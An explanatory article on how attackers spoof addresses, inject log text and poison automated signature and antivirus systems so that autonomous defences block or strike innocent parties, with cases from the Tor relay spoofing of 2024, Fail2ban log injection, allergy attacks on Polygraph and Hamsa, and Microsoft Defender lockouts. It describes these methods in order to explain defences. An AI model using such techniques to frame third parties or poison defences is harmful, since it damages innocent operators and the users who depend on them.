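# Spoofing and false-flag attacks that trick defensive AI into striking innocent systems

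## What does it mean to trick a defence into striking the wrong system?

Defensive AI is software that detects attacks on computers and chooses or carries out a response with little or no human review. Some of its responses harm another system. It may block a machine's traffic, delete a file, shut down an account or, in the extreme case, break into the computer from which an attack seems to come. Any such response counts here as a strike, whether it harms a stranger or the organisation that installed the software. Before it strikes, the software must identify the hostile system from evidence that an adversary can often forge. Spoofing means forging an identifying mark, such as the source address on network traffic, so that activity seems to come from someone else. In a false flag, the attacker stages the attack to make another specific, real party look responsible.

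In an interview published by Wired in August 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), warned that an alleged NSA program called MonsterMind could strike the wrong system. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks, and could fire back without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to originate in Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

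Nobody has shown publicly that MonsterMind exists, and reports at the time differed on its status. The Christian Science Monitor described it as "in the works", and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA's 'MonsterMind' Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers* described an unfinished system that could theoretically strike back. *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014), on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, described a program already in use. All three drew on the same interview, so they cannot corroborate one another, and the NSA declined to comment on specifics. Snowden's worry applies to any software that picks its own targets, whether or not MonsterMind is real.

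### From attack to strike

An automated response takes four steps: the software observes activity, identifies the source, decides what to do and acts. A forger can interfere with each step, as the following design shows. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, described a design for software agents that would hunt enemy malware aboard military vehicles, vessels and drones. They wrote for a NATO research group and assumed that jamming or radio silence would often cut the agent off from human help. To their knowledge, no agent with such abilities existed yet.

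Observation begins with what the architecture calls percepts, which are items of information about the agent's surroundings, such as a change to the file system or a signal that someone has touched a decoy web page. The agent's data services check incoming records for format and consistency, but a false record can pass both checks, because a spoofed address is formatted like any other. At this step the forger only has to put misleading evidence where the agent will see it, for instance by leaving a harmless file that contains a signature, a pattern that the defence treats as proof of malice.

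Identifying the source is harder, and the blueprint has no separate function for it. A component called world state identification compares the system's present state with learned patterns of trouble, and a match triggers planning. This comparison can show that something is wrong without identifying who is responsible. In an example from Kott and colleagues, technicians connect an infected maintenance computer to a parked vehicle, and the malware spreads to the system that steers the vehicle. After the technicians disconnect their equipment, the malware starts scanning the vehicle's network. The agent correctly reports that the scanning comes from the steering system, but only a later search of the logs reveals the infection's likely route from the maintenance computer.

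Over the internet, an attacker can make that chain much longer. The attacker can also imitate another hacking group's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the habits by which analysts recognise that group. An NSA newsletter, reported on by Scientific American, noted that different intruders can use the same malware, hide their location or pretend to be someone else. A US House subcommittee concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction would be impractical and quite likely unconstitutional, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

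In the third step, the agent uses its judgement of the situation to choose a response. In the blueprint, a planning component draws up possible responses from a stored repertoire, and a selection component ranks them by factors such as cost, speed and risk. A forger who knows roughly how much suspicious activity triggers a harsh response can supply that much. The agent also learns on the fly from the data it gathers, so an intruder who can shape those data for long enough might shift what it treats as trouble. Warnings from other agents can also raise its state of alarm, so one compromised agent might alarm the rest.

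After acting, the agent monitors the effects and revises its plan if they are unsatisfactory. This is sensible against ordinary malware, but an intruder who forges symptoms and keeps them going after a mild response may draw a harsher one. Kott and colleagues do not test that possibility, but it follows from the feedback loop they describe.

### Three wrong victims

The hospital in Snowden's example is a framed third party. Its computers did not send the attack traffic, and the evidence that points to them is false. A defender who could verify where the traffic came from would not strike the hospital.

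Verifying the source of an attack does not protect the innocent owner of a hijacked host, a machine that really does send attack traffic. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Snowden also warned that MonsterMind could hit compromised computers in a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. Sean Sullivan, a consultant at the security company F-Secure, added that those computers might belong to American citizens or to allies of the United States. In such cases, the defence correctly identifies the machine but wrongly treats its owner as the attacker. Striking the machine is also less clearly wrong, because blocking it stops a real attack. The owner may have to put up with being blocked for a while, but wiping the computer is hard to defend on the same grounds.

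Attackers can also turn a defence against the organisation it protects. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, describes attackers who trigger a defence's containment measures so that it locks its own organisation out. Enriquez tried this on Microsoft Defender, a commercial security suite, in a test network with 18 user accounts. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), he simulated an intruder using several of the accounts, and Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, which left the domain inaccessible. Such an attacker doesn't need to disguise where the activity comes from, only to provoke a response that does more damage than the intrusion would have.

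The test used one small network, so it cannot show how often this would work in a large company with tuned settings. Microsoft had no comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that administrators can exclude chosen users, devices and address ranges, and can reverse automated responses at any time.

### How much harm a strike does

A mistaken strike can cut off its victim's communications for a few minutes or ruin a machine. The table ranks the main kinds of mistaken strike from mildest to most severe, based on how much harm they typically do and how easy that harm is to reverse.

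| Strike | Effect on the wrong victim | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Loses contact with the defender's network | The defender removes a rule |
| Report | May lose service if a provider believes the complaint | The provider has to change its mind |
| Quarantine | A file or machine stays intact but cut off | The defender releases it |
| Delete | Data or software disappears | A backup, if one exists |
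| Disable | An account, machine or service stops, with everything that depends on it | Reactivation at best, replacement at worst |
| Hack back | An outsider enters or damages the victim's system | Repair by the victim, who may not know what happened |

The order is rough, because the number of systems or accounts affected can matter more than the type of action. Deleting one replaceable file does less harm than blocking a hospital's whole network. Suspending a single account is easy to reverse, but suspending every administrator account may lock out the people who would reverse it. Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo all of Defender's automatic actions, though this helps most when someone on the team still has a working account.

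Hacking back, also called counter-intrusion, comes last partly because the defender is working on someone else's equipment without knowing enough about it. Snowden claimed that the NSA tried to break into a major Syrian internet router in 2012 and disabled it by mistake, temporarily crippling internet access in the country. If his account is right, the agency targeted the router it meant to and still caused unintended damage. The law also limits hacking back by private defenders.

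A Duck of Minerva post distinguished between the first and last rows of the table. It called automatic blocking morally and legally unproblematic, but argued that if a defence can stop an attack by blocking it, there is no good reason to strike back without human oversight. The argument against unsupervised retaliation is strong because it holds even if the defender has identified the source correctly. The post's easy acceptance of blocking is less convincing, because a block or a complaint can also hit a framed party, as operators of the Tor anonymity network learned in 2024 when someone spoofed their addresses.

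Kott and colleagues instead limit their agent by location. It may delete or quarantine software on its own authority, under rules of engagement, but only on the computer where it resides. This protects outsiders almost completely but leaves the risk with the defender's own side. They acknowledge in their blueprint that the agent may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data, and that its designers have to weigh this against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing.

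That comparison works when the enemy's attack and the agent's error are separate dangers, but much less well when the enemy is trying to cause the error. In the parked vehicle example, the agents end by isolating the affected systems, which does no harm because the vehicle is not moving. If an enemy could trigger the same isolation while the vehicle was on the road, the defensive action would itself do the damage.

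### Accidental and provoked errors

A false positive is a harmless system or file that a defence judges hostile. Engineers usually measure how often this happens by running the software over a large sample of ordinary activity. Write *D* for the ordinary mix of harmless inputs, and let *f(x)* = 1 mean that the software strikes when it sees input *x*. The false positive rate is then

P( *f(x)* = 1 ), with *x* drawn from *D*.

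Suppose the rate of mistaken strikes is one in a million. On ten million harmless events a day, the defender should expect about ten a day, scattered over whichever systems happened to look odd. An adversary searches for any input they can produce that makes the defence strike an innocent system, rather than drawing inputs from *D*. If one such input keeps working, the adversary can send it repeatedly, and the chance of a mistaken strike on each attempt may be close to one. The measured rate is still one in a million, because it is an average over ordinary inputs. It does not limit how often the defence errs when someone chooses the input on purpose.

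Published figures for current products are averages of this sort. Microsoft states that Defender keeps a confidence level of 99 percent or higher for containment actions, "based on real production data", by which it means the precision of its detectors. Precision usually means the share of positive verdicts that are correct. In an invented example, a product carries out 10,000 containments in a month across all its customers, and 100 of them are mistaken, so its precision is 99 percent. If a forger provokes 18 more mistakes, all at one firm, and the firm stops working because every employee is locked out, precision falls only to about 98.8 percent (9,900 out of 10,018).

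Precision might not change. In Enriquez's test, the simulated intruder's behaviour really was hostile, so a scorer could fairly mark the detection as correct. The harm came from how broad the response was, which precision does not measure.

The ordinary error rate is still of some use, because a defence that rarely errs by accident may also be harder to fool with forged evidence. Defender correlates signals from devices, identities, email and applications instead of acting on a single indicator (a trace such as an address or a file fingerprint), and forging several consistent signals should be harder than forging one. Measuring how much harder requires tests in which somebody actively tries to cause the mistake. A record of production traffic cannot replace those tests unless it happens to contain such attempts. Attackers can also choose when to provoke an error. Johannes Ullrich, dean of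 research at SANS, told CSO Online that attackers can use badly configured automation to disrupt administrators' accounts and so delay the response to an intrusion.

By 2026, such automation was in ordinary commercial use. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work at the security vendor Horizon3.ai, write that autonomous AI components are increasingly replacing policies set by operators in the leading products for protecting individual computers. Microsoft Defender can cut a device off from the network, block addresses and suspend user accounts without waiting for approval, and Microsoft recommends that customers let it remediate threats fully automatically. In one incident that Microsoft describes, Defender isolated a company's computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert, before any analyst had acted.

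## How can forged traffic make defenders cut off third parties?

An attacker can get a third party cut off through blocklists and automated complaints, even if the defender has no counter-hacking program like the alleged MonsterMind. Many of these systems act on the source address of incoming traffic, which the sender can forge.

### Why a packet can carry a false source address

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying a source address and a destination address. Routers need only the destination to deliver a packet, so one with a false source address still arrives, like a letter with someone else's return address. The internet's basic protocols include no explicit notion of authenticity, according to the page for *Spoofer*, a measurement project at the San Diego research group CAIDA. The protocols leave security to the machines at each end.

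Most web, email and remote-login traffic uses TCP, a protocol that opens every connection with a three-step handshake. The client sends a request (a SYN packet), the server replies with a SYN-ACK packet that includes a random number, and the client must return an acknowledgement (an ACK) that matches this number. If the client forged its source address, the server's reply goes to the real owner of that address and the forger never sees the number. The number has 32 bits, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. The real owner's computer never sent a request, so it normally answers with a reset (an RST packet), which ends the attempt. Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* shows this in a comparison of forged and genuine connections.

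An attacker can still complete a handshake in the framed machine's name if they can read or divert traffic on its way to that machine. An outsider could do the same with some older systems, which chose predictable sequence numbers. Both methods require far more than the ability to send a forged packet.

A lone SYN packet, which requests a connection, is weak evidence of who sent it. Many defences still count it against the apparent sender, because intruders often begin by sending SYN packets to thousands of machines to see which ones answer.

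### From bank addresses to Tor relays

In April 2019 someone sent forged requests across the internet that appeared to come from Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and SunTrust. In CyberScoop's article *Someone is spoofing big bank IP addresses*, Andrew Morris, the founder of GreyNoise, a company that maps internet scanning, said the volume was too low to overwhelm anybody. He suggested the sender wanted firewalls and other security products to block the banks.

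Some products did make the mistake. ThreatSTOP, which supplies lists of addresses to block, describes its own case in *Bank IP Address Spoofing*. One of its suppliers listed every address that sent even a single packet to the supplier's honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers), whether or not a handshake followed. ThreatSTOP's customers then saw false positives. The company dropped that source from its main policies and exempted more addresses from blocking.

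In 2024 someone used the same method against Tor, an anonymity network that passes encrypted traffic through several of its thousands of relays so that a website cannot easily tell who is visiting. Only exit relays connect to ordinary websites. The forger mainly sent requests with the addresses of non-exit relays, which exchange traffic with Tor users and other relays and do not need to probe outside servers. Other forged requests carried the addresses of Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of working relays.

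Tor's directory authorities began receiving complaints on 20 October, according to the Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (Gus, 2024). On 29 October, the hosting company Hetzner forwarded a complaint to Pierre Bourdon, who ran a non-exit relay. A firm called WatchdogCyberDefense had reported 25 connection attempts in about 73 minutes, apparently from his server, to port 22, which is normally used for remote logins.

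Bourdon (2024), in *One weird trick to get the whole planet to send abuse complaints*, reconstructed the probable scheme. The attacker found a network that let forged packets out and used it to send connection requests to port 22 on machines all over the internet, perhaps favouring honeypots and networks known to complain automatically. Each request gave a relay's address as its source, so the attacker needed no access to the relay or the company that hosted it. The recipients' software complained to that company, which might shut the server down if it received enough complaints. Blocklists also spread the address further.

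A scanner learns nothing from such requests, because the answers go to somebody else. Bourdon inferred that the aim was to provoke complaints. Another operator's experience fits this well. He told the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024) that he had eleven addresses at Hetzner, three of them running relays, and that only those three drew complaints.

### How stray replies helped to clear the relays

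Bourdon first suspected malware, the usual reason a server starts scanning other people's machines. He spent an hour or two looking for odd processes, changed files and unusual traffic, and found nothing. He also watched the traffic from the hypervisor, the software layer beneath his virtual server, where malware on the server could not easily hide it.

He had been recording packets that left his server for port 22. When he also recorded incoming traffic, he saw resets arriving from port 22 on machines he had never contacted. A reset refuses a connection, so these machines must have received requests that carried his address, although his server had sent none. Network engineers call these stray replies backscatter. His other relays, in other countries and with other providers, were receiving the same backscatter at the same time.

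This is good evidence, but the replies alone don't prove that a server is innocent. Someone who controlled a guilty server could have fake resets sent to it, since a reset is also a packet with a forgeable source. Bourdon's stronger evidence is that nothing left his machine, which a hosting company can check on its own equipment without taking the customer's word. Another operator ran a more direct test by blocking all traffic from his machine to the complaining firm's network on 30 October. He still received a complaint about connections on 3 November. The forged packets never passed through his machine, so the block could not stop them, but it made the accusation very hard to sustain.

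Backscatter can also be a nuisance in itself. Akamai's *Financial Services Attack Economy* (2019) reported that several financial firms saw floods of SYN-ACK packets at their data centres in March 2019. Tor relays received backscatter only at a low rate, which is partly why operators had to look for it.

### What the campaign cost Tor

In the mailing-list thread *Update: Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), operators reported that hosting companies responded very differently to the same sort of complaint. Hetzner's legal staff told Bourdon that they did not usually act on such reports. Vultr closed one operator's four tickets after he explained the attack. Ionos locked the account of an operator with ten servers, and only two were back by 8 November. She wondered whether her many very cheap servers had looked suspicious for other reasons, so the forged scans may not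 be the whole explanation. Another provider shut down a relay without asking its owner anything. One operator also described a complaint about nine connection attempts over two days, and an engineer at MIT had received one based on three SYN packets.

Blocking the directory authorities threatened more relays at once. A provider that cut off traffic to most of the authorities could make a relay disappear from Tor's list even if nobody had suspended it. Gus told operators to check for this and asked for help persuading providers to lift such blocks.

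Morris advised hosting companies to ignore the complaints about port 22 while he and his partners traced the traffic, according to *Someone is attacking Tor right now*, a forum discussion. On 7 November the Tor Project announced that they had found the origin and shut it down. The announcement did not name the culprit or explain the tracing, which annoyed some operators. One of them reported forged packets as late as 9 November. Roger Dingledine, a co-founder of Tor, thought this was more likely a benign misreading or a new attacker than a sign that the original campaign had never fully stopped, but no one in the thread established which it was. Complaints certainly continued after the traffic stopped, because some complainants and hosts were still working through a backlog.

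Gus wrote that the attack took only a few relays offline temporarily and did not affect users. He later gave OCCRP a figure of 50 to 150 relays, published in *Unknown Hackers Crashed the Darknet During the US Election*. Even 150 is a small part of a network of thousands, so the headline seems exaggerated. Relay operators lost time, and some permanently lost servers. Nobody has a complete count because most operators do not read the mailing list.

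The motive is still uncertain. The attackers boasted on a blog that they were punishing people who distribute child abuse material. Morris suspected an attempt to hinder Tor around the US election of 5 November. Steven Murdoch, a security engineering professor at University College London, saw little reason for anyone to attack Tor for that purpose.

### Bans that come from text in a log

Some defences can ban an innocent address even when every packet carries its true source. Daniel Cid's *Log injection* (June 2007) described this problem in DenyHosts, BlockHosts and Fail2ban, three free tools that protect servers against password guessing. The tools search the server's log for lines that record failed logins and ban an address once it has appeared on enough of them.

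A log line mixes the server's own text with text supplied by the visitor, such as a user name. Cid found that the tools searched these lines with loose patterns, so visitors could supply text that resembled the server's report of a failed login from an address of their choice. The tool would then ban that address instead of the visitor's. With DenyHosts, five repetitions were enough by default. A visitor could also supply a word that stood for every address, which locked everyone out of the server's remote-login service.

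Cid's method was a variation on an older one. In *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, a reply to Cid's announcement, Tavis Ormandy (2007) wrote that he had discussed several such attacks the year before and considered the software "fundamentally flawed". Cid answered that Fail2ban and DenyHosts had already blocked the earlier attack, which used the user name, and that his own used a different log line. The Fail2ban and BlockHosts developers fixed the new flaw after he contacted them. DenyHosts had no official patch when he published, but Cid supplied a fix that anchored the pattern to the end of the line, where the server's own text appeared.

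That history partly supports Ormandy's criticism. Each patch stopped attackers from exploiting one kind of log line, but the tools still inferred addresses from text that mixed trusted and untrusted content. A tool that takes the address directly from the network connection avoids this problem, but a language model that reads raw logs may face a new form of it.

### Filtering forged addresses at the sending network

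The oldest remedy for spoofing is to filter packets near their sender. A provider knows which addresses it has assigned to a customer, so it can discard any packet from that customer with a different source address. This recommendation is known as BCP 38, and its first version dates from 1998. Providers have to filter near the sender because, as Bourdon pointed out, a large carrier in the middle of the internet legitimately passes on traffic from almost everywhere, so it has no short list of permitted sources to check against.

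If the attacker's provider had filtered this way, the Tor campaign could not have started from that network. But the provider pays for a filter that mostly protects other people. As CAIDA notes, a network that filters its own customers' traffic can still receive forged packets from other networks.

CAIDA measures the result through volunteers, who run a program that sends packets with forged source addresses from their own connections to test servers around the world. The next table shows the latest year's results from CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*. It counts autonomous systems, which are networks controlled by a single organisation, such as an internet provider. IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer addressing schemes. Most home routers translate addresses, which is called NAT. This often stops forged packets whatever the provider does, so the tests without NAT are a better measure of what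 providers themselves do.

| Tests | Networks tested | Networks at least partly open to spoofing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4, without NAT | 777 | 202 | 26.0% |
| IPv4, with and without NAT | 2,686 | 579 | 21.6% |
| IPv6, without NAT | 842 | 244 | 29.0% |

These shares come from volunteers, not a random sample, and CAIDA says the project's funding has lapsed. Still, earlier figures are similar. In a 2013 article for the Internet Society, the project's researchers estimated that about 25 percent of networks permitted spoofing. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, put the share at a quarter or more of the networks tested in the year to August 2019. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) cited CAIDA figures of 21.4 percent for IPv4 and 25.9 percent for IPv6. Any progress since 2013 is too small to show in these numbers.

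Another kind of measurement suggests that filtering is patchy. *Martians Among Us* (2025) examined packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet, such as the private addresses used inside homes and offices, and found that a growing number of networks pass them along. It also cites an earlier study in which 72 percent of the members of a large European exchange point sent such packets. Many of these packets may come from misconfigured equipment, and a network that lets private addresses out might still stop a customer from forging a bank's address.

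A forger needs only one network that does not filter out false source addresses. If 26 percent of networks permit spoofing and an attacker tries ten at random, the chance that all ten block the attempt is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 percent. Even if only 5 percent of networks permitted spoofing, an attacker who tried fifty would succeed about 92 times in 100. Real attackers probably have better chances than this, because they can ask around for a lax host instead of choosing at random. Some filters also check only that the source lies within a large block of addresses, so a customer can still frame anyone else in the block. Filtering is still worth having because it leaves fewer usable networks and makes those easier to trace, but a defender cannot assume that the sender of a given packet was behind a filter.

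### Acting only on completed connections

A defender can adopt the other remedy without anyone else's cooperation, by penalizing an address only after it has completed a handshake. Under that rule, the forged requests in the Tor case would have produced no complaints. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) described the traffic as failed login attempts, but a forger who cannot complete a handshake cannot submit a password.

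GreyNoise applies the test to its own data, labeling an address "spoofable" if it has sent traffic but never completed a handshake. Of 242,666 new addresses that appeared to be in Hong Kong, GreyNoise labeled 241,964 (99.7 percent) spoofable and classed them as unknown, not malicious. A list like the one that misled ThreatSTOP would have marked them all as hostile.

Checking for a completed handshake can be difficult in practice. According to Active Countermeasures, blocklist maintainers often receive only addresses from their sources, or only the opening SYN packets, which look the same whether forged or genuine. Even with the full exchange, matching requests to replies on a busy link takes a lot of memory and processing. Every line in the complaint against Bourdon's server recorded a connection that the firewall had denied, and a firewall that denies requests immediately prevents anyone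 from completing a handshake. To apply the test, the defender has to answer some requests, for example by running a honeypot.

Where the defender cannot do that, other clues may help. Rapid7's *The Masked Synger Investigating a Traffic Phenomenon* (2020) examined a wave of apparently forged scans and found that none completed a handshake. The hop counters, which fall by one at each router, also varied wildly between packets sent milliseconds apart, supposedly from the same machine. A more careful forger could keep those counters steady, so steady counters are only weak evidence that traffic is genuine. SecurityWeek reported that WatchdogCyberDefense said afterwards it had started work on a way to identify spoofed addresses.

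The test can also miss genuine scanners, because some send bare requests first and complete a connection later, if at all. Missing them does little harm when the response is a complaint or a lasting ban, because a request that goes no further cannot log in or steal anything. A flood, however, can do damage without a completed connection. An attacker can overwhelm a server with SYN packets alone, or with traffic under UDP, which has no handshake, so the defender has to discard those packets without waiting for proof of where they came from. The defender can do this without complaining to the supposed sender's host.

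The test would have stopped Cid's attack only if the tools had applied it to the address they were about to ban. Cid completed his connections from his real address, but the tools banned a different one, which they had read in the text he sent.

### When the address is genuine and the owner is innocent

Both remedies can show, at best, which machine sent the traffic. An intruder who controls someone else's server sends packets from that server's real address, so the packets pass the provider's filter. The server also receives the replies, so it can complete the handshake. GreyNoise recorded an intruder preparing a compromised server to relay further intrusions in this way.

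Better verification could make things worse for the owner of a hijacked host if a hosting company takes proof that the traffic came from the machine as proof that the owner sent it. A complaint about such a machine can look exactly like the one Bourdon received, and a search for malware like the one he carried out would tell the two cases apart. A company that deletes the server before anyone has searched it may also destroy the evidence of who broke in.

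## How can a defence be made to damage what it protects?

Many defences learn what to block from traffic and files that strangers send them. Others search a computer's files, including logs and databases that record what strangers type, for known malicious patterns. In either case, an attacker can plant something that makes the defence treat legitimate traffic, programs or data as hostile.

### How a system writes its own signatures

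Worms are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. In the mid-2000s, analysts wrote most signatures by hand and could not keep pace with fast worms (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006, *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*). Researchers therefore designed systems to write signatures automatically. Several attacks were later tested on two of these systems, Polygraph (2005) and Hamsa (2006).

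Such a system first sorts incoming traffic into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. The sorting is usually rough, because accurate methods slow a server down too much to run on all traffic, according to *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006). One system, Honeycomb, puts everything that reaches a honeypot into the suspicious pool. Another, Autograph, does the same with traffic from any machine that has scanned too many unused addresses.

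The system then looks for tokens, which are strings of bytes that the suspicious samples share. A worm can encrypt most of itself differently in each copy, but a few bytes usually have to stay the same because the flaw it exploits requires them. Those bytes make a good signature, and the firewall blocks any traffic that matches it.

Polygraph can combine tokens in several ways. Its conjunction signatures match only traffic that contains every token on a list. Its Bayes signatures give each piece of traffic a score, which is the product, over all the listed tokens it contains, of

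P( token | suspicious pool ) / P( token | innocuous pool )

and block anything that scores above a threshold. The innocuous pool also works as a safety check, because Polygraph sets the threshold so that the signature would block no more than a small chosen share of that pool.

### Allergy attacks

This design assumes that the suspicious pool contains mostly attacks. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) described an "allergy attack", in which somebody deliberately fills the pool with traffic that resembles legitimate use. The system extracts what those samples share and blocks all traffic that matches, including legitimate traffic, which denies service to the network it protects.

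Autograph's sorting rule suggests that an attacker needs little to turn a defence against innocent users. The attacker's machine scans the network until Autograph classifies it as infected, then requests a page in the way ordinary visitors do. Autograph marks these requests as suspicious and may generate a signature that blocks everyone who requests that page. The machine sends this traffic from its real address and can complete every handshake, so the tests that would have protected the Tor relays don't help. The signature also affects more people than a ban on one address would, because it applies to every sender.

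To avoid blocking normal traffic, a defence can check each new signature against a corpus, a stored sample of that traffic, and discard any signature that matches too much of it. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argued that this fails whenever normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice. They devised two attacks that a corpus check cannot stop. According to their analysis and experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa, these attacks would block between 10 and 100 percent of web requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com.

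Polygraph's design shows that a corpus gives weak protection, partly because of its age. Its designers proposed using an older recording of traffic, so that a new worm would not already be in it. But a recording from last month contains no requests for a news story published today, so a signature that blocks the story would pass the check. A fresher recording would include the story, but it would also give an attacker the chance to put the worm's own tokens into the "normal" sample. Any signature that blocked the worm would then appear to block ordinary traffic too.

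The check also has to tolerate some errors. Newsome and colleagues reported that in their examples a few odd samples in the innocuous pool made it impossible to reach zero false positives without missing every real worm. If the system tolerates a false positive rate of 1 percent, a signature that blocks every request for a page drawing 0.5 percent of the traffic would pass. If the system checks signatures one at a time, twenty such signatures aimed at different pages could together block 10 percent of all requests. Blocking some pages also does more damage than their traffic suggests, because visitors pass through them to reach the rest of a site. Chung and Mok measured the damage with a metric based on PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by the links between them.

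These results came from research systems. Newsome and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody had yet deployed automatic worm signatures widely, and most web traffic is now encrypted, so a device on the network can no longer read the contents of most requests. The figures for the three websites are therefore a poor guide to what would happen today. The argument about the corpus still applies to any defence that tests its new rules on a sample of past activity.

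### When poisoned training lets attacks through

An attacker can also corrupt the training of such a system so that it misses the worm. In the noise injection attack of Perdisci and colleagues, each copy of the worm travels with a harmless decoy that shares some random bytes with it but lacks the bytes the exploit needs. Polygraph groups samples to separate worms from noise, first merging the pair whose shared strings would block the smallest amount of ordinary traffic. Two copies of the worm share only a few short strings, but a worm and its decoy share longer random ones that almost never occur in ordinary traffic. Polygraph therefore pairs the worm with its decoy and writes a signature from bytes that the next copy will not contain.

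One decoy per worm makes the suspicious pool 50 percent noise, which was already enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures. Its designers had reported that it could handle at least 80 percent noise, but they had accidental noise in mind, so both figures can be right.

The attacks in *Paragraph* need no decoys, because every sample in the suspicious pool is a real worm. In a red herring attack, the worm carries extra tokens that it does not need. A conjunction signature then requires those tokens too, and later copies that leave some of them out escape it. Suppose each copy includes each of *α* useless tokens with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about *αp^s* of the tokens will have appeared in all of them and entered the signature. A new copy evades the signature unless it happens to carry every one, so the expected share of missed worms is

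*F(s)* = 1 − *p*^(*αp^s*)

With 400 useless tokens and *p* = 0.995, Polygraph would still miss about 70 percent of worms after collecting 100 samples. Hamsa, which stops adding tokens once a signature is specific enough, would miss only 5 percent. In a simulated outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, Polygraph contained an ordinary shape-changing worm after about 5,000 infections, but red herrings raised that number to more than 300,000.

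Newsome and colleagues' correlated outlier attack can also cause either kind of harm. The worm carries tokens copied from one type of legitimate request. Suppose ten such tokens appear together in 5 percent of ordinary traffic, and each copy of the worm carries three of them, chosen at random. Each token then appears in 30 percent of worm samples, six times its rate in ordinary traffic. A legitimate request with all ten tokens gets a Bayes score of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the bytes the exploit needs appear in one in 100,000 ordinary requests, the worm scores 6³ × 100,000, or about 22 million.

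In this invented example, the legitimate requests look more hostile than the worm, so every threshold that catches the worm also blocks them. The defender must either let the worm through or lose 5 percent of its legitimate traffic. Newsome and colleagues expected few sites to accept that loss, so the attack would mostly let worms through. But they noted that an attacker could choose the borrowed tokens to make the defence block one chosen type of request.

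They recommended closely monitoring the vulnerable program as it runs, to see which bytes cause it to fail. This would keep harmless traffic from a suspicious machine out of the suspicious pool, and tokens that play no part in the exploit out of the signature. Such monitoring is harder to deploy than a device that only reads traffic, and Perdisci and colleagues argued that it cannot always prevent noise injection.

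### Clean programs that antivirus software learned to block

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malicious. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked for Microsoft, explained in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that someone had poisoned the company's automated systems a day earlier with hundreds of crafted files. This was an allergy attack on a commercial product, using files instead of network traffic.

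The attacker inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies used to detect malware into clean programs. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that about 300 such files reached Microsoft through VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many companies' products and shares the files with those companies. Microsoft's automation mistook the altered files for disguised malware and wrote a signature based on a clean part of the code. The genuine printer software contained the same code, so the signature matched it too.

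About 2,000 junk files followed from late April. Batchelder and Jia thought the sender was now looking for weaknesses in the signatures. Some signatures relied on a short checksum, a number computed from a file's contents that different files can share. One junk file matched the checksum of a clean program and almost caused another false detection. Microsoft changed that type of signature to require a match on a much longer fingerprint, and updated its automation to recognise clean files that someone had altered. It also searched three months of records for signs that anyone had used its product to attack a chosen victim, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

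The attack spread more easily because companies exchanged samples. Many vendors passed the crafted files on and wrote signatures for them. Two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Products that flagged these harmless files could therefore score better in a comparison, which gave vendors a reason to copy one another's mistakes.

### The allegation against Kaspersky

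In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, had accused it of being behind some of these attacks (carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*). They said that for more than ten years, mainly between 2009 and 2013, the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his software.

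Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the accusations in a statement on the day of publication, calling them "meritless and simply false". It said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. Reuters reported that the attack caused Kaspersky's software to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

Kaspersky had openly run a related experiment. It uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal and labelled them malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 companies had flagged them too, according to its January 2010 presentation. Reuters reported ten files and Kaspersky 20. Kaspersky said the files were useless and could not have caused trouble, and that it wanted to expose vendors who copied verdicts without examining files. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian competitor Dr.Web, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity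 (2015) that his company had done something similar. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and about half of all the products did so a week later.

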